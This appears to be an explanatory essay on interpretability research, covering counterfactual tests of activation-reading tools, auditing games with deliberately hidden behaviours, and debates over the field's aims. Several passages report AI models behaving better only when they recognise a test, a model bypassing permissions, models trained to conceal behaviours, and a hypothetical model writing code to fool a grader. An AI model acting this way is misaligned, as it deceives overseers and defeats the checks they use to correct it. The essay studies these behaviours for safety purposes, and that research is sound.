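The experiment on the research model that was most useful for preventing a repeat changed the model's instructions. Anthropic added a command, which the original exercise had lacked, for ending the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. When Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it found its target down, the model used the command within four turns every time.

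## Checking whether internal evidence adds to the transcript

The Mythos 5 investigation did not settle whether Anthropic learned anything from the internal readings that a careful reader of the transcript would have missed. One way to find out is to test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the agent will do in a different situation, a standard researchers call counterfactual simulatability. For example, if "the agent issued the refund because the customer sounded angry" is a good explanation, it should help someone predict what the agent will do when the complaint is calmer, and anyone can rerun the agent to check.

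*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applied it to three tools that read activations, and none improved the predictions.

### Building the test

The researchers first needed many unexpected behaviours and a record of how each one changed when the prompt was edited, so they built an automated procedure called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It samples 30 responses from a model to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 picks out unexpected behaviours that occur in at least 30% of the responses. An agent that also runs on Claude Opus 4.6 then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, samples 30 new responses after each one, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. Finally, a language model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation of the behaviour.

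In one investigation, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, that multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. With the values 10 and 2 it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the parameters `a` and `b` cut that to 1 in 30, so the original names were evidently misleading the model. Removing the surrounding code made no real difference, and adding a comment explaining what the parameters do still left the error rate at 73%.

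Such explanations can be incomplete, so Karvonen and colleagues scored predictions only against the measured rates. Each prediction concerned a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit moved the rate by 50 points or more and false if it moved the rate by 15 or less, and they discarded claims that fell in between.

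The gap protects the labels from sampling noise. Suppose a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit has no effect on it. With 30 responses before and 30 after, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 0.13

Chance will often move the rate by 15 points, but a move of 50 would be nearly four standard errors. The false claims are also hard to dismiss, because they come from edits that the investigating agent had thought worth trying. The researchers had 1,294 claims about Gemma after removing vague explanations, edits that changed several things at once and effects that did not recur.

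### Three tools, no improvement

A predictor agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and a claim, then gave the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also call an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle up to five times. They could read the model's activations but not change them or the prompt, because then they could have run the experiment instead of predicting its result.

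Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, describe how an oracle receives the activations it has to interpret. They put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, followed by a question. At an early layer, they add an activation v from the studied model to the oracle's own state h at each placeholder, after rescaling v to the same length as h:

new h = h + |h| × v / |v|

The oracle was trained on about a million examples with known answers. The tasks were to predict the text before or after the activations, answer yes-or-no questions about a passage, and describe instructions given to a chatbot. An investigator can therefore ask it a specific question, whereas an NLA only produces a general description.

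The table gives the AUROC of each predictor on the Gemma claims.

| Evidence available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

The tools made almost no difference for Opus and GPT-5.5, but the NLA and the SAE made Gemini considerably worse. When Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of tool calls and token positions for Opus, AUROC changed by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. In a similar comparison elsewhere in the paper, the interval extended about 0.02 either way, so the test would probably have detected a gain much larger than 0.02.

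The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, with or without written reasoning, and for all 4,433 Gemma claims before filtering. Claude Fable 5 adjusted each tool's prompts and settings overnight and found no improvement either. The transcript-only scores are well below the maximum, but nobody knows how much a better tool could improve on them, because the effects of some edits may be unpredictable without running them.

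### The cause and the behaviour without the link

To find out why the tools failed, Karvonen and colleagues examined the NLA's descriptions for 479 claims in which the edit really had changed the behaviour. The descriptions almost always mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but explicitly described one as causing the other in only three cases (0.6%). Checking every token of the transcript, instead of only those the predictor had chosen, raised the figure to 1.2%.

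Vaguer hints were more common, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But adding them to the transcript-only prediction changed its AUROC by just 0.001, so they mostly repeated information already in the transcript.

The tools did change the predictors' answers. The NLA reversed the predictor's answer on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones, usually to "this edit will have no effect". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. Across all claims, it fell by about two percentage points. The NLA seems mainly to have made the predictor less likely to predict an effect, perhaps because the predictor treated anything missing from the descriptions as not being a cause.

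In one of the paper's examples, Gemma had tools for the streaming site Twitch, and a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set, without naming a channel. Gemma called `Get Channel Goals` with the channel "xqc". At those tokens, the NLA's description was about giving examples of famous streamers, which fits, since xQc is one. The predictor inferred that Gemma had come up with a well-known name, and lowered its probability that the proposed edit would matter from 0.56 to 0.32.

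The edit was to a different tool in the list, whose channel parameter defaulted to "xqc". Changing that default to "testchannel_abc123" eliminated the behaviour, so the name had come from the tool list. An activation at "xqc" could easily represent what the name refers to without recording where it came from. The NLA's description may even have been accurate, since Gemma might copy only defaults it recognises as streamers' names. Trying the names of other famous and obscure streamers as the default would show whether recognition matters.

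Written reasoning can mislead in the same way. Qwen3-8B always chose *Phineas and Ferb* from a list of 14 shows to write about, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. But the show was first in the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 when the tool had returned 492. Editing the prompt could show whether the error depended on the model's earlier calculation, but not whether the model registered the mismatch as it answered. The activation oracle's reading of the model's activations, which described a subtly wrong answer, is fallible evidence that it did.

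The oracle was less necessary for finding the cause. Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour to two older Claude models but withheld the published explanation, which was that Opus 4.6 had worked out the answer itself. The first guess matched that explanation in all 20 attempts. They did the same for the unexpected Russian reply, the planned rhymes and the disputed triangle area, and the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Still, a good guess was usually available without internal evidence, so the harder task was to establish which guess was right.

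### Asking the model to predict itself

Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour, using more than 36,000 claims with measured outcomes for each model. On new claims, their AUROCs were within 0.03 of the AUROC Opus 4.8 achieved by reading the same transcripts.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on claims about Llama 3.1 8B, and Llama on claims about Qwen. Each model predicted the other about as well as the other predicted itself. The training therefore probably taught the models what kinds of edit tend to matter, so the results don't show that they were inspecting their own activations.

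Training the models to explain themselves in their own words worked less well. Their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were often specific, confident and wrong. For the same reason, an operator who asks an agent why it issued a refund should be wary of a detailed answer.

### Where the same tools had helped

Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools for their success in auditing games, in which an investigator tries to discover something that researchers have deliberately trained into a model. In a game called Taboo, the model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues' oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. When the secret was an encoded instruction in the prompt, the oracle succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

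A larger set of games gave more mixed results. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate them. On one version trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat alone. An SAE raised that to 8 runs and an activation oracle to 14, but two methods that used only text succeeded in 15.

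That version came from the easiest group to investigate, models that learned the behaviour from documents describing it and received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. In this group, tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger kind, these tools lowered the rate by three to four percentage points. The best method overall used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. It succeeded 58.0% of the time, compared with 35.5% for chat alone.

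The contrast with CHIVE makes sense if training a secret into a model adds something to its activations that the prompt does not contain. In Taboo, an investigator can look for a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. When Gemma copied "xqc", the cause was already in the prompt, along with hundreds of other details that a reading might mention. *Building Better Activation Oracles* raises the related problem that an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text. Its answer could then be correct without adding anything to the transcript.

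In the refund case, these tools therefore look more promising if the investigator suspects that training gave the agent a hidden tendency. If the cause is a sentence in a policy page, editing the page is probably more informative.

### How far the negative result reaches

Karvonen and colleagues describe their test as a proxy. Predicting the result of an edit has no use in itself, because anyone who can sample the model can run the edit and see the result. Interpretability tools matter most when such an experiment is impossible, but the test cannot cover those cases because there would be no measured result to check the prediction against.

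The behaviours were also fairly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. In a shorter account of the work, Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, might have a clearer internal representation. That is possible, but failure on simple behaviours with checkable causes gives little reason to expect success on difficult ones.

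Samuel Marks, one of the researchers, expands on this in a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the same account. He considers the test fair and lowered his opinion of the tools, but he had always expected them to be most useful where experiments on the prompt are hardest to run. For instance, a model might avoid harming someone only because it classifies the situation as a test, and its output might not mention this. Checking this by editing the prompt would require a realistic scenario with an opportunity for serious harm, which is difficult to build.

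The sample is also limited for studying agents. Fewer than 9% of the prompts involved tools or system instructions, transcripts were at most 8,000 characters long, and responses without written reasoning stopped at 500 tokens. A person reading 1,880 actions could miss a detail that an interpretability tool would flag, although the tool would produce far more text to search through.

There is some evidence that reading an agent's logs can indicate where a run went wrong. In *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a language model judged agents' logs against a list of common faults without knowing whether the runs had succeeded. Losing track of the state of the task was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones, but this association doesn't show that the fault caused the failures.

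The CHIVE results also affect how to read the system cards for new models. A statement such as "the model viewed its permissions bypass as legitimate" describes a belief, but it is reassuring only if the model would have respected the restriction without that belief. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such causal claims as "suggestive evidence" when they rest on the outputs of interpretability tools. They also suggest separating what the transcript already showed from what only the tool revealed. An investigator could do this by writing down a prediction based on the transcript before looking at any internal readings.

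### What should interpretability aim for?

Researchers already disagreed about the field's aims before CHIVE. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that any explanation short enough for a person to follow could capture the behaviour of a model whose weights fill terabytes. They argue that compression would lose the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also argue that the field has a poor record, citing a 2023 study of a model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers needed months to find the components behind one task, and those components explained less when the task's format changed slightly.

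The argument about size is convincing for a whole model but weaker for a single call to `get_weather`, which might depend on only a small part of the model. Potts also disputes the criticism of interpretability's record. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he replies that interpretability has already improved AI systems, for example when the discovery of attention heads that copy repeated sequences led to better model designs. Those benefits are real, but they don't show that anyone can explain an agent's decisions.

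Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down approach that studies and controls patterns of activity across many neurons. CHIVE gives this approach little support. Activation oracles and NLAs are closer to it than to the approach Hendrycks and Hiscott criticise, because they describe whole activations without tracing neurons or circuits, but they did not help either.

Nanda and colleagues took a middle position in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025. Their team had given up on fully reverse-engineering models, partly because of self-repair and the added complexity of agents' tool calls. They want researchers to choose a measurable task linked to a safety goal and try the simplest methods first. They propose, for example, predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. CHIVE later provided a very similar test.

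Their main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in some tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Subtracting a steering vector for this recognition raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8%. A vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts worked best, and SAEs did no better. CHIVE excluded interventions, so its results don't count against this use. But Nanda and colleagues warn that researchers must check whether such a change comes from reduced test awareness or from a side effect of steering.

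In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao defends the original goal of fully understanding models. He compares testing a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that knowing why a safety method works makes it easier to predict when it will fail.

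His preferred route includes training models that are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a model's weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. On 20 simple Python tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance.

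One circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. If the threshold were 0.1, two opening brackets in 10 tokens would give an average of 0.2 and the model would close both, but the same two in 40 tokens would give 0.05 and it would close only one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause this mistake, and found that they did so in the circuit, the complete model and ordinary models of similar ability.

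Here a mechanistic explanation passed the kind of test that the activation readings failed. But the tasks had only two possible answers, and the researchers took about a day to interpret each of three circuits by hand. They consider sparse models very inefficient and unlikely ever to match the best systems. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single weights in sparse models have an understandable role, unlike those in ordinary models. To explain a deployed agent, researchers would have to link a sparse model to the ordinary model the agent runs on, and work on this is at an early stage.

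One reply to Gao's post argues that full understanding is unattainable because a person would have to rule out any hidden structure elsewhere in the model that could invalidate the explanation. Ablation partly addresses this objection in the small sparse models, where the circuits still worked when everything outside them was held at its average value. The objection is much harder to address in a large model with self-repair.

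*the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that researchers who follow the pragmatic approach do the extra work of studying a model's internals, then compete on a score against methods that need only text. It predicts that they will abandon work that improves understanding but not the score. The post adds that NLAs may improve neither, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which part of the description.

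CHIVE supports the first half of this criticism, because the tools performed worse than a method that needs fewer resources. The second half is less persuasive, because a test of prediction measures one kind of understanding, and examining the failures showed that the readings lacked causal links. Karvonen and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for this. Current tools may miss links that are present in the activations, in which case better tools of the same kind could help. Or finding the links may require access to the model's weights or circuits, which would favour Gao's approach.

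Giving the predictor an attribution graph of the original response would be one way to choose between these, and it requires no edit to the prompt. For the Twitch call, the graph might well lead back to the default value in the tool list.
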